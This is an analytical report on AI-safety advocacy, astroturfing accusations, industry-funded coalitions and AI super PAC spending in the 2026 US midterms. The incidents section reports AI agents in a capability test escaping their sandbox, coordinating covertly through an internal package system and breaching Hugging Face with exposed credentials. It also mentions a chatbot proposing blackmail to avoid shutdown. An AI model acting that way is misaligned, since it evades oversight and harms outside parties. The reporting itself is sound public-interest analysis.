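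Humans First's funding is only partly public. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that "we have not taken any money from" Dustin Moskovitz, and that Moskovitz had not given to the center for several years. But the center, which had received more than $10 million from Moskovitz's grantmaker by early 2024, lent Humans First the money to start up. As of August, the group had not repaid the loan, and Kremer would not say how large it was. Humans First also did not answer Transformer's question about other funders.

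Kremer now seems to control the group. Her new advisers and staff include several people from Trump's campaigns, and the group's priorities have drifted from those of its founders. In October it published a platform that includes export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Many AI safety advocates want export controls, but they don't usually call for visa restrictions. A lender that has not been repaid can still have influence. The center did not respond to Transformer's questions.

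The supporters are real, though there may not be many of them. Logan Dobson of the consulting firm Targeted Victory was apparently wrong to claim that a photograph showed AI-generated protesters. Fox reported thin crowds at five of the protests. If every protest had been the size of the one in Kenilworth, there would have been a little over 4,000 protesters nationwide.

Humans First does worst on whether its supporters know who is behind it. Before the protests, it told Axios that it was giving "grassroots conservatives" a voice (*Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*, 2026). Some protesters were progressives, and many knew little about the group. They wanted to stop a particular data center. A legislator would be mistaken to take them for supporters of Kremer's politics or of rules on catastrophic risk.

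So the charge fits the founding of Humans First much better than it fits the protests.

### OpenAI's child-safety coalition

The partnership between the AI company OpenAI and Common Sense Media is a better-documented case. In the 2025 session, lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed a California bill on children's use of chatbots, which Common Sense Media co-sponsored. The governor vetoed the bill that October. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then proposed competing ballot measures, which they merged into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act on 9 January 2026 (Common Sense Media, 2026). KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* called the partnership a surprise because the two had often been at odds.

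Other advocates objected to the deal. John Bennett of the advocacy group CITED complained that Common Sense Media had negotiated with OpenAI without the groups it had been working with, according to LAist. In March the privacy group EPIC (2026) and others urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that it protected children too narrowly and limited families' ability to sue.

That same month, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition was asking child-safety organisations to endorse proposals such as age verification and limits on advertising to children. Many of its emails did not make clear that OpenAI was funding the effort. Gizmodo's *Group pushing age verification requirements for AI*, citing the San Francisco Standard, reports that OpenAI was the coalition's sole funder and was not mentioned on its website. Some leaders learned of the funding only after the coalition had announced itself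 publicly, and at least two members left. "It's a very grimy feeling," one organiser said, as quoted in Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*.

According to *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*, coalition members and an OpenAI executive replied that they were fighting for the country's strictest law on AI and child safety. This reply defends the policy without explaining the emails.

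OpenAI had disclosed its role to the state. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), filed in California on 22 January, gives the committee's full name, which includes "sponsored by OpenAI". Anyone could have found the sponsor in this filing, just as they could have found the Center for AI Safety's employees in the incorporation records of Humans First. But few people search state filings before they answer an email or join a protest, so these records did little to inform the people each group was recruiting.

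The table applies the five questions to both groups and to Innovation Council Action. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, runs Innovation Council Action, and Trump's adviser David Sacks has endorsed it, according to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*.

| Question | Humans First | Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | Innovation Council Action |
|---|---|---|---|
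| Who started it? | Center for AI Safety employees, with Joe Allen | Lawyers working for OpenAI | People close to Trump |
| Who pays? | A loan from the center; other funders unknown | OpenAI | Undisclosed |
| Who decides? | Kremer, as far as outsiders can tell | OpenAI, according to Futurism | Budowich |
| Are the supporters real? | Yes, though many came to oppose a local data centre | Yes, established child-safety groups | No public membership found |
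| Do they know who is behind it? | Many protesters did not | Several groups found out late | Does not arise |

Innovation Council Action isn't astroturf, because it doesn't present itself as a citizens' movement. But it has revealed less about its money than the group its adviser criticised. It claimed to have $100 million, but nearly three months after its launch, Transformer could find no record of political spending. A video Innovation Council Action had posted on YouTube in April had 15 views.

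### Paid creators

ControlAI had a similar problem reaching people through its own YouTube channel, where its videos drew a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. It did far better by paying people who already had an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and that a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million.

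View counts are weak evidence that a video persuaded anyone. The creators themselves may not be persuaded. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, said he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposing view seriously.

The Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators for eight weeks, during which 60% of what they publish must concern AI's effects on society, such as workplace automation or catastrophe. Its cohort of about a dozen included former climate activists and someone who used to make videos about romance novels. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly covers AI and jobs for an audience that is about 70% women and includes many people in the African diaspora. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since 2025 through a larger programme, on which it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

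These programmes want large audiences, and alarming videos often get them. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety and spoke at the fellowship's closing event, described a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped at first, but it reached 10 million views after Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". The new title had some basis in the research, but it emphasised a minor detail from deep in Anthropic's paper to attract clicks.

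On the light-touch side, Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, has also reportedly paid influencers to promote American AI and to present China's progress as a threat to jobs, privacy and national security. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* attributes the findings to WIRED. OpenAI says its president, Greg Brockman, gave to Leading the Future in a personal capacity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

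The safety groups have been more open about these payments. ControlAI's chief executive spoke on the record about its work with creators, and the Future of Life Institute states its monthly budget on its application form, but the public learned about Build American AI's campaign from a journalist's investigation. Viewers of a video from either side still depend on its creator to tell them who paid.

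## Incidents, insiders' warnings and the charge of coordination

Two events in the summer of 2026 got Congress to listen to AI safety advocates, which their advertising had failed to do. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems, and in September a researcher quit Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Critics close to the Trump administration replied that effective altruists had planned the public reaction.

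### From Hugging Face to Jacob Coxon

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had lowered their safeguards and prompted them to develop "complex attack paths", according to Metz in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. The models escaped a test environment that should have kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for secret information that would help them with the test.

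*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) summarises OpenAI's later investigation. It found that the agents had turned an internal system for software packages into a message board, where they coordinated without human direction. They found Hugging Face login details exposed online and used them along with weaknesses in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

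Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it publicly on 21 July. Advocates could now point to a real case of AI agents getting around their controls, and the company responsible had confirmed it. Two days later Representative Ted Lieu cited the intrusion when he introduced his off-switch bill.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, counts 1,300 signatories and reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support. On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, which it called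 a "warning shot". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also links to an investigation that METR released the same day.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that the companies' safety work is real but not enough to counter the competitive pressure they are under.

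Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). In the same week, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its models breaking into real systems during tests.

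Coxon's thread had more than 123 million views within a day, according to *Follow the Power* by Alexander Muse in Amuse on X. Senator Bernie Sanders cited it the next morning in support of a ban on superintelligence, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois mentioned it 42 minutes later. The Stanford Review counts 27 members of Congress who reposted the thread.

By then Coxon was making a more limited claim on television. Infobae's *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026) reports that he told NBC that current models pose no significant risk, and told CNN that the worst they can do is hack something. He was worried about the models that would exist in a year or so. On 12 September Dario Amodei published his call for a slower pace, and the heads of three rival companies endorsed it within hours.

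### Lawmakers start asking for meetings

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After the summer's events, he went to Washington to see one representative, and other members kept stopping by. "We must have had six members coming through frantically asking a bunch of questions," he told Intelligencer, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. They wanted to know how much time was left and what they should do. By comparison, ControlAI's US staff had needed about nine months to brief 18 members of Congress.

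Soares is an advocate describing his own success, and one busy afternoon can't establish a trend. But his account fits other evidence of demand. The Democratic pollster David Shor found that the importance voters attach to AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

Representative Greg Casar took the danger seriously before Coxon said anything. According to Mowshowitz, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, persuaded him. Casar and Sanders announced their bill five days before Coxon resigned. Coxon therefore gave Casar, who was already convinced, a better chance of being heard. The members who crowded into Soares's meeting may be different, since Soares thought they were asking such questions for the first time.

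That autumn a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Three of the five witnesses came from groups that study or warn about dangerous AI: Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, displayed a slide about Hugging Face.

Mowshowitz reprints an account by Tenobrus, a pseudonymous observer who watched the hearing. Tenobrus wrote that every senator there already knew plenty of details about the incident, and that one asked whether Congress should simply make recursive self-improvement illegal. It seemed to him that they all wanted new legislation and much tougher liability for developers. They disagreed more about China: one senator thought its government would never let AI run wild and would therefore stop too, while another said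 China "isn't concerned with human life". Tenobrus was delighted by what he heard and may have overstated the consensus, and a subcommittee is a small part of the Senate.

Outside Congress, the Federal Trade Commission began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking incidents and loss of control, and California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about Hugging Face. These inquiries make it hard to attribute the official reaction to one movement, because a break-in of this kind would interest regulators whether or not anyone lobbied them.

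### The charge

On the All-In podcast, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called Coxon's resignation an orchestrated operation. Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026) prints the remarks in French. Sacks complained that Coxon had produced no data, documents or hidden facts. This is a reasonable objection to calling him a "whistleblower", a label Coxon also rejects. Coxon was making a forecast, and when WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered "No, not yet."

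Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, had already described the post as the start of a sophisticated publicity operation. Much of the case depends on timing. The Wall Street Journal published its story at 7:46 pm Eastern, 18 minutes before Coxon's thread appeared, so somebody must have briefed the paper in advance. Coxon's account had almost no history, yet professional advocates Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and Kokotajlo all shared the thread within 15 minutes.

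Kokotajlo also had an episode of Joe Rogan's podcast coming out around the same time. Sacks added that Coxon had arranged to appear on All-In and then cancelled that morning, though nervousness about a hostile interview would explain the cancellation just as well.

The critics also looked at Coxon's past. Townhall (2026) reports that he received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a programme run by Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. Max Nadeau, who works on technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, was the 14th person to repost the thread.

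Sacks argued that all three of the first advocates work for groups funded by Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund does list grants for Encode AI and the AI Futures Project. For Wildeford's group, Muse cites the fund's recommendation for the AI Policy *Institute*, but Wildeford works for the AI Policy *Network*, and Muse doesn't explain how the two are connected.

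Sacks also suggested a motive, saying "the ultimate target is open source". A developer can't recall an open model or monitor its use after releasing it. Muse argues that a law requiring developers to be able to do either would shut out open models and leave the market to a few large companies such as Anthropic. Some licensing schemes could well have that effect. That would give Anthropic a reason to welcome Coxon's warning, but it doesn't show that anybody planned the warning for that purpose.

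The Stanford Review extends the charge to the whole summer. It claims that effective altruists used the Hugging Face incident, the open letter and Coxon's resignation to win public support for a slowdown that the government would impose. Several of its assertions can be compared with records from the organisations involved and with other reporting:

| The Stanford Review's assertion | What other records show | Result |
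|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 21 July | Hugging Face had reported an intrusion on 16 July | Right for OpenAI only |
| Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after the disclosure | He and Representative Lori Trahan had circulated a draft in June | Right date, but the work began before the incident |
| The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Encode AI | The fund's 2025 list includes $516,000 for it | Confirmed |
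| Tallinn founded and leads both that fund and the Future of Life Institute | The institute's president is Anthony Aguirre | Wrong about who leads the institute |
| Coefficient Giving is a major donor to Redwood Research | Coefficient reports a grant of more than $70 million | Confirmed |
| METR published its investigation on 26 August | OpenAI's statement of that date links to it | Confirmed |

The financial links are better supported than the claims based on them. The Stanford Review also says Anthropic is the top contributor to Obernolte's campaign and the second-largest to Lieu's. Federal law bars companies from giving their own money to candidates, so the ranking must count donations from employees or a company PAC. The ranking can't explain a bill whose sponsors had been negotiating the text for weeks before the disclosure.

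Many of the remaining links are personal. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and used to work for the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. His colleague Steven Adler once donated to a PAC that gets most of its money from a group Anthropic funds. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, started a student effective altruism society. METR grew out of an organisation founded by Paul Christiano, who once shared a home with Amodei.

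Together, these links show that many of the people involved belong to one small professional and social world, but some of the links prove very little. Anyone can open a forum account. The Stanford Review also counts Adler's time at the Roots of Progress Institute, but the institute promotes technological progress, so his time there is weak evidence of a plot to slow it down.

METR's ties to Anthropic deserve more attention because METR was investigating Anthropic's main competitor. But readers don't have to rely on METR, because OpenAI described the break-in in its own technical report and had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

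### Coxon's account

Coxon says he decided to leave the industry on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. Those people quickly spread his statements, according to *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile syndicated in Hindustan Times. On 9 September, Bret Baier of Fox News asked him whether he had worked with "any third parties" on the whistleblowing and going public. "Not at all," Coxon replied.

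Coxon gave the Washington Post a narrower answer, saying that he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before posting it. The law professor and blogger Althouse (2026), in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, pointed out that he could still have worked with individuals, or with organisations after posting. According to RedState's partisan account, *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), Coxon also told the newspaper that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post. RedState says he presented the chat as coming afterwards.

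On 24 September the news site Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with Coxon as the thread spread. It cited two people with knowledge of the arrangement and an email of 9 September in which the firm tried to book him for an interview. The firm represents Yudkowsky and works with Soares's institute. Its clients have also included the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, so its work isn't limited to one movement. Neither Coxon nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions.

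Most of this is consistent, because a person can decide alone to resign, ask friends how to do it, brief a newspaper and accept professional help the next day. The email came after the post, so it doesn't contradict what Coxon told the Washington Post.

Pirate Wires also found, according to RedState, that the firm had booked interviews for Soares in advance to coincide with Coxon's announcement. This finding is more awkward for Coxon because, if it is right, people at the firm knew about the announcement beforehand. But they might have heard about it from Soares, or from someone Coxon had asked for advice, without Coxon hiring the firm.

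His answer to Baier is much harder to defend. He had sought advice from people in AI safety, and on the day of the interview a publicity firm was apparently trying to book him elsewhere. "Not at all" might be true of his decision to resign, but it was at best misleading as an answer about how he went public.

### Four different claims

People arguing over Coxon often conflate four claims: that he meant what he wrote, that someone arranged the publicity, that allied groups spread it, and that a funder directed them. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next.

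There is good evidence that Coxon was sincere. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He still holds equity in OpenAI, which could lose value in a general slowdown. He also told Axios that he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, an admission that would have hurt his case if he were trying to invent a scandal. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accuses the movement of orchestrating the affair but still calls Coxon's fear "heartfelt".

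Sacks went further and suggested that Coxon may have joined Anthropic already planning to leave in this way. Coxon's scholarship and his years among London's rationalists show that he had long known these ideas. But when a friend tried to talk him out of pretraining work at OpenAI because it might be dangerous, Coxon stayed. A former OpenAI colleague called him a "normal researcher". He switched to safety research at Anthropic only a week before resigning. This doesn't rule out a plan, but it looks more like someone slowly changing his mind. Muse, who otherwise defends Sacks, concedes that the scholarship and Coxon's London connections "fit either story".

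Someone arranged part of the publicity. The Journal had its story ready before the thread appeared, as is normal for an embargoed exclusive, which companies also use to announce products. Coxon could have contacted the paper himself, but the public record doesn't show who did. The claim that a communications firm later became involved rests on Pirate Wires' sources and email, and the firm hasn't confirmed it.

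No one seriously disputes that allied groups amplified the warning. Coxon acknowledges the group chat, the Journal describes the network, and the early reposts are public. The speed of those reposts is weaker evidence of coordination than the critics think, because the Journal's story had already been online for 18 minutes and could have alerted the advocates. But because the group chat existed, coincidence isn't a very good explanation either.

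Amplification also has limits. Ten friends and three advocates can give a post its first push, but they can't make 27 members of Congress repost it. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* argues that no fake grassroots campaign could get 100 million views in a day, or the AI industry would have a much better image. This is a good argument against the claim that the public response was manufactured, but it doesn't show that the launch was spontaneous, since a well-planned launch can also meet a real public mood.

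As Muse concedes, the critics have produced no direct evidence for the last claim, that a funder directed the groups. Their evidence is shared funding, which one would expect whether or not a funder gave directions. Tallinn's fund and Coefficient Giving support many of the organisations that work on catastrophic risk, and people at those organisations are also the most likely to share a warning about extinction, with or without instructions. Almost any group of early reposters from this field would probably have the same few donors.

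Funders also choose groups that already agree with them. Encode AI's staff would have liked Coxon's message before Tallinn's fund gave them anything, and that agreement helps explain both the grant and the repost. The dates also weaken the theory, because the fund announced its 2025 grants before Coxon joined Anthropic and so can't have made them to promote his resignation.

The money still mattered, because grants pay for people who follow AI news all day, know reporters and have large audiences. Such people can spread a warning within minutes without anyone telling them to. One can reasonably say that Tallinn helped build the network that Coxon's post reached, but showing that he directed what it did that evening would require different evidence.

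A campaign on the light-touch side shows that evidence of direction can exist. Marketing agencies working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video promoting its message about China. They made one of these offers to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, and she published an account of the campaign. A staff member at one agency told her the campaign's aims. Her reporting links a payer, a price and a message, but no comparable evidence links Tallinn to the reposts. Messages between Coxon and the Journal, the times in his group chat and the firm's booking records would answer most of the remaining questions, but the people who hold them have not published them.

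## Election spending for and against AI regulation

Super PACs must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) which candidates they support or oppose and how much they spend, so outsiders can follow AI money more easily in elections than in most other kinds of advocacy. Two rival networks did most of the AI-related election spending in the 2026 midterms, and both get much of their known money from people who work in AI or invest in it.

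### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants a single, industry-friendly set of national rules for AI. Its leaders are Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide, according to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026). Vlasto used to be a spokesman for Fairshake, a super PAC through which the cryptocurrency industry rewards allies in both parties and punishes critics. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's structure. Leading the Future's main committee passes most of the money it collects to Think Big, which works on Democratic races, and American Mission, which works on Republican ones. Another committee, Building the Future, began advertising for supporters of data centers in mid-October 2026.

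Four people supplied over 90% of the roughly $81 million that these committees raised. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. These figures come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker the writer Molly White builds from FEC filings. The smaller donors included the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity.

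Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later as a counterweight. Its Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, its Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and a bipartisan committee also called Public First sends money to both. The network favours transparency rules for frontier developers and limits on chip exports, and opposes overriding state AI laws.

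Anthropic employees gave these super PACs about $3.2 million, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Dario Amodei gave $1 million, Peter Lofgren just under $1 million, Shauna Kravec $500,000 and Jan Leike $400,000. But much more came from Public First Action, the network's 501(c)(4), which doesn't have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, $15.4 million of it from Public First Action.

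Guardrails Alliance joined in June 2026. Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched it with support from technology workers and unions. AI safety researchers also back it, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). It is much smaller, with about $5 million to spend, according to *A tech worker-backed PAC is bringing a $5M knife* (2026). Unlike Public First, it is openly hostile to the Trump administration. Thomas accused the administration and the technology sector of an "autocratic takeover".

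### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million, with $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). At first, journalists thought this money was for elections. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* described the February gift as help in fighting Leading the Future in congressional races.

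Anthropic had barred Public First from using the gift to influence federal elections, but neither said so until a reporter asked, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The mistaken belief that the gift could be used this way probably helped Public First, because it made the group look like a match for Leading the Future before it had shown that it could spend on that scale. When Anthropic announced the July gift, it said that neither donation could be used to influence an election at any level of government (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026)).

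The restriction limits Public First Action's election spending less than it seems to, because the group can pay for staff, research and public education with Anthropic's money and save other donors' money for elections. Anthropic's gifts can also raise the amount that tax law lets the group spend on elections. Election work may not be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must stay below half of the group's spending. If Public First Action spends $40 million on education, it can spend nearly $40 million more on elections than it otherwise could. Nothing public shows whether the group has used Anthropic's gifts in either way.

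Some reports also overstate Anthropic's share of the money. Scripps News reported in September that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. But the group had already passed $80 million by 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and Anthropic gave its second $20 million three weeks later. The total must therefore have been more than $100 million, and Anthropic's share less than 40%.

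### Why the totals differ

Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported only $50.3 million for that period to the FEC (2026). NOTUS (2026) explains that the larger figure also covers affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. It may include pledges too, since Andreessen and Horowitz did not pay half of their $50 million until February 2026. The group later advertised $140 million in commitments, but Brockman has since backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million.

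Reports of spending differ even more:

| What is counted | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Independent expenditures in federal primaries | $27.4 million | $23.3 million |
| Independent expenditures in all federal races | $37.3 million | About $26 million |
| Everything spent on the midterms, according to Bloomberg | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by the group's own count |

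An independent expenditure is spending on a message that urges people to vote for or against a candidate and is not coordinated with any campaign. The first row combines Citation Needed's October figure for Public First with a figure for Leading the Future from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. This row is fairly reliable because the two figures add up to the $50.7 million that *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports from the Intercept's analysis of FEC records. The $26 million for Public First is less exact because it combines figures from two trackers and two dates.

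The bottom row, from a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit, is the only one that shows Public First as the bigger spender. Figures for independent expenditures in federal races exclude state elections, salaries, issue advertising and gifts to other committees. Public First sent $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, and Leading the Future advertised in the race for governor of Florida. These examples fall far short of explaining the $37 million difference between Public First's own total and the trackers' totals. The FEC figures are the better measure of which side spent more on federal candidates, and they put Leading the Future ahead.

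Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a larger figure of more than $180 million for gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups. The center, which wants strict limits on election spending, describes these gifts as an effort to elect sympathetic candidates. It names Anthropic among the givers but, at least in its headline figure, does not separate money for elections from money that the company had barred from being spent on them.

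Both networks were small next to the largest political spenders. Fairshake spent $166 million on the midterms, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

More than 40% of the two networks' primary spending went to one contest in Manhattan, the Democratic primary for retiring Representative Jerry Nadler's seat. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state assembly member who wrote New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models. Leading the Future chose him as its first target.

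These were the main outside spenders with known totals:

| Spender | Aim | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | Elect Bores | $13.2 million to $15 million |
| A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg | Elect Micah Lasher | $10 million |
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Defeat Bores | $8.2 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | Elect Bores | $175,000 |

The first row gives a range because two trackers list different totals, $13.2 million in Citation Needed and $15.03 million in Transformer. Both rely on FEC filings, but they may treat late or amended reports differently. Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, also set up a super PAC to help Bores.

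Public First's network spent most of its money on the race in the last two weeks. Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $3.9 million by 9 June, according to a filing in the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), and therefore spent at least $9 million after that. Four Anthropic employees together gave the network more than $2 million between 8 and 11 June.

Bores lost on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1%, Bores had 35% and Jack Schlossberg had 11%. Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Bloomberg had endorsed Lasher.

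About $18 million was spent on Lasher's side, compared with $15 million on Bores's. Lasher's total falls to $8 million if it leaves out Bloomberg's super PAC, which in practice was also working against Bores. Lasher's endorsements would have made him a strong candidate in any case. Nobody can tell from this one result what effect either network's advertising had.

Many observers think Leading the Future's attacks helped Bores. The attacks let him present himself as the candidate the AI industry feared, which is useful in a Democratic primary. They also attracted money to his side, since Public First exists to counter Leading the Future. Bores said "their spending really served to elevate the issue of AI", though he has an interest in seeing it that way, having made AI regulation the main theme of his career.

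The argument would be stronger with good polling from before and after the attacks. In the spring, each network gave Transformer a poll showing that its own advertising was working, but the two polls differed widely on the state of the race (Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*). Campaigns tend to release polls that flatter them. Showing that Bores gained support while under attack also isn't enough, because even more advertising supported him. The attacks might have lost him votes directly and still helped him by prompting Public First to spend millions on his behalf.

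There is better evidence that the attacks hurt Leading the Future in fundraising. Public First Action said it raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time of the vote, which its organisers attributed to anger at the other side's spending. OpenAI's employees objected strongly to Brockman's support for Leading the Future, and he withdrew his planned second gift. Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he would not give again. Leading the Future defeated its target but lost at least $25 million in expected donations, three times what it had spent against him.

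Bores's defeat may still have scared other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's supporters had wanted to show that an outspoken advocate of AI regulation could win. After his loss, a cautious legislator might conclude that writing an AI safety law isn't worth the trouble.

### The November results

Both networks cut their spending sharply after the primaries. By Sledge's count, only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centers and AI systems "no one asked for". The same Bloomberg article reports an exit poll in which two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good.

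Public hostility to AI is a good explanation for Leading the Future's retreat from general elections. It had $34 million available in late October, and Fairshake, the group it was modeled on, had spent heavily on contested general elections in 2024. But hostility can't explain why Public First also held back, spending only $1.1 million on general elections by 26 October, since voters were mostly on its side. Public First may have run short of money, as Jobs and Democracy PAC had only $670,000 left at the end of September. Leading the Future says it concentrated on primaries because voters know less about the candidates at that stage, so money has more effect. That reason would apply to both networks.

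Bloomberg's count of the results looks very good for Leading the Future:

| | Candidates for Congress backed | Won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 48 | 41 | 85% |
| Public First | 17 | 10 | 59% |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when Bloomberg published its count. Public First's winners include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who each wrote a major state AI law.

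These win rates are weak evidence of the money's effect. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly any record on AI. If 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 97% chance of winning without its help, and the other eight had even chances, it could expect about 43 wins without spending anything, slightly more than it got. The 97% is only an illustration, but any group can raise its win rate by choosing candidates who are already likely to win.

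American Mission's network backed strong candidates from the first primaries onward. American Mission spent about $1.26 million on two Texas Republicans who won easily enough to avoid a run-off, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*. In May the network backed Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, who were already front-runners with Trump's endorsement, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Public First's Republican super PAC also spent about $808,000 on Hern, so two networks that disagree about state AI laws can both claim his success.

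Leading the Future did much worse in competitive races. It spent the most that autumn on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Reports of its spending on her range from $2 million to $5.2 million, mostly because some include one of its committees and others include two. Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana also lost after American Mission spent more than $500,000 on each, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

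All three were Republicans in a Democratic year, so their defeats don't prove that the advertising failed. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) calculates the share of each group's general-election money that went to the winning side. The share was 3% of $345 million for SLF PAC, a large Republican group working on Senate races, and 100% of $281 million for WinSenate, which supports Democrats. The skill of the groups' strategists doesn't by itself explain a gap that large. Public First's 17 candidates likewise included several Republicans who lost, including Scott Singer, who was defeated by a Democratic incumbent in Florida.

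Win rates also count every candidate equally, regardless of how much a group spent on each. Bores was one of Public First's 17 candidates but accounted for more than half of its federal spending. His defeat was Leading the Future's best-known success, but it isn't included in that network's win rate, which covers only candidates the network supported.

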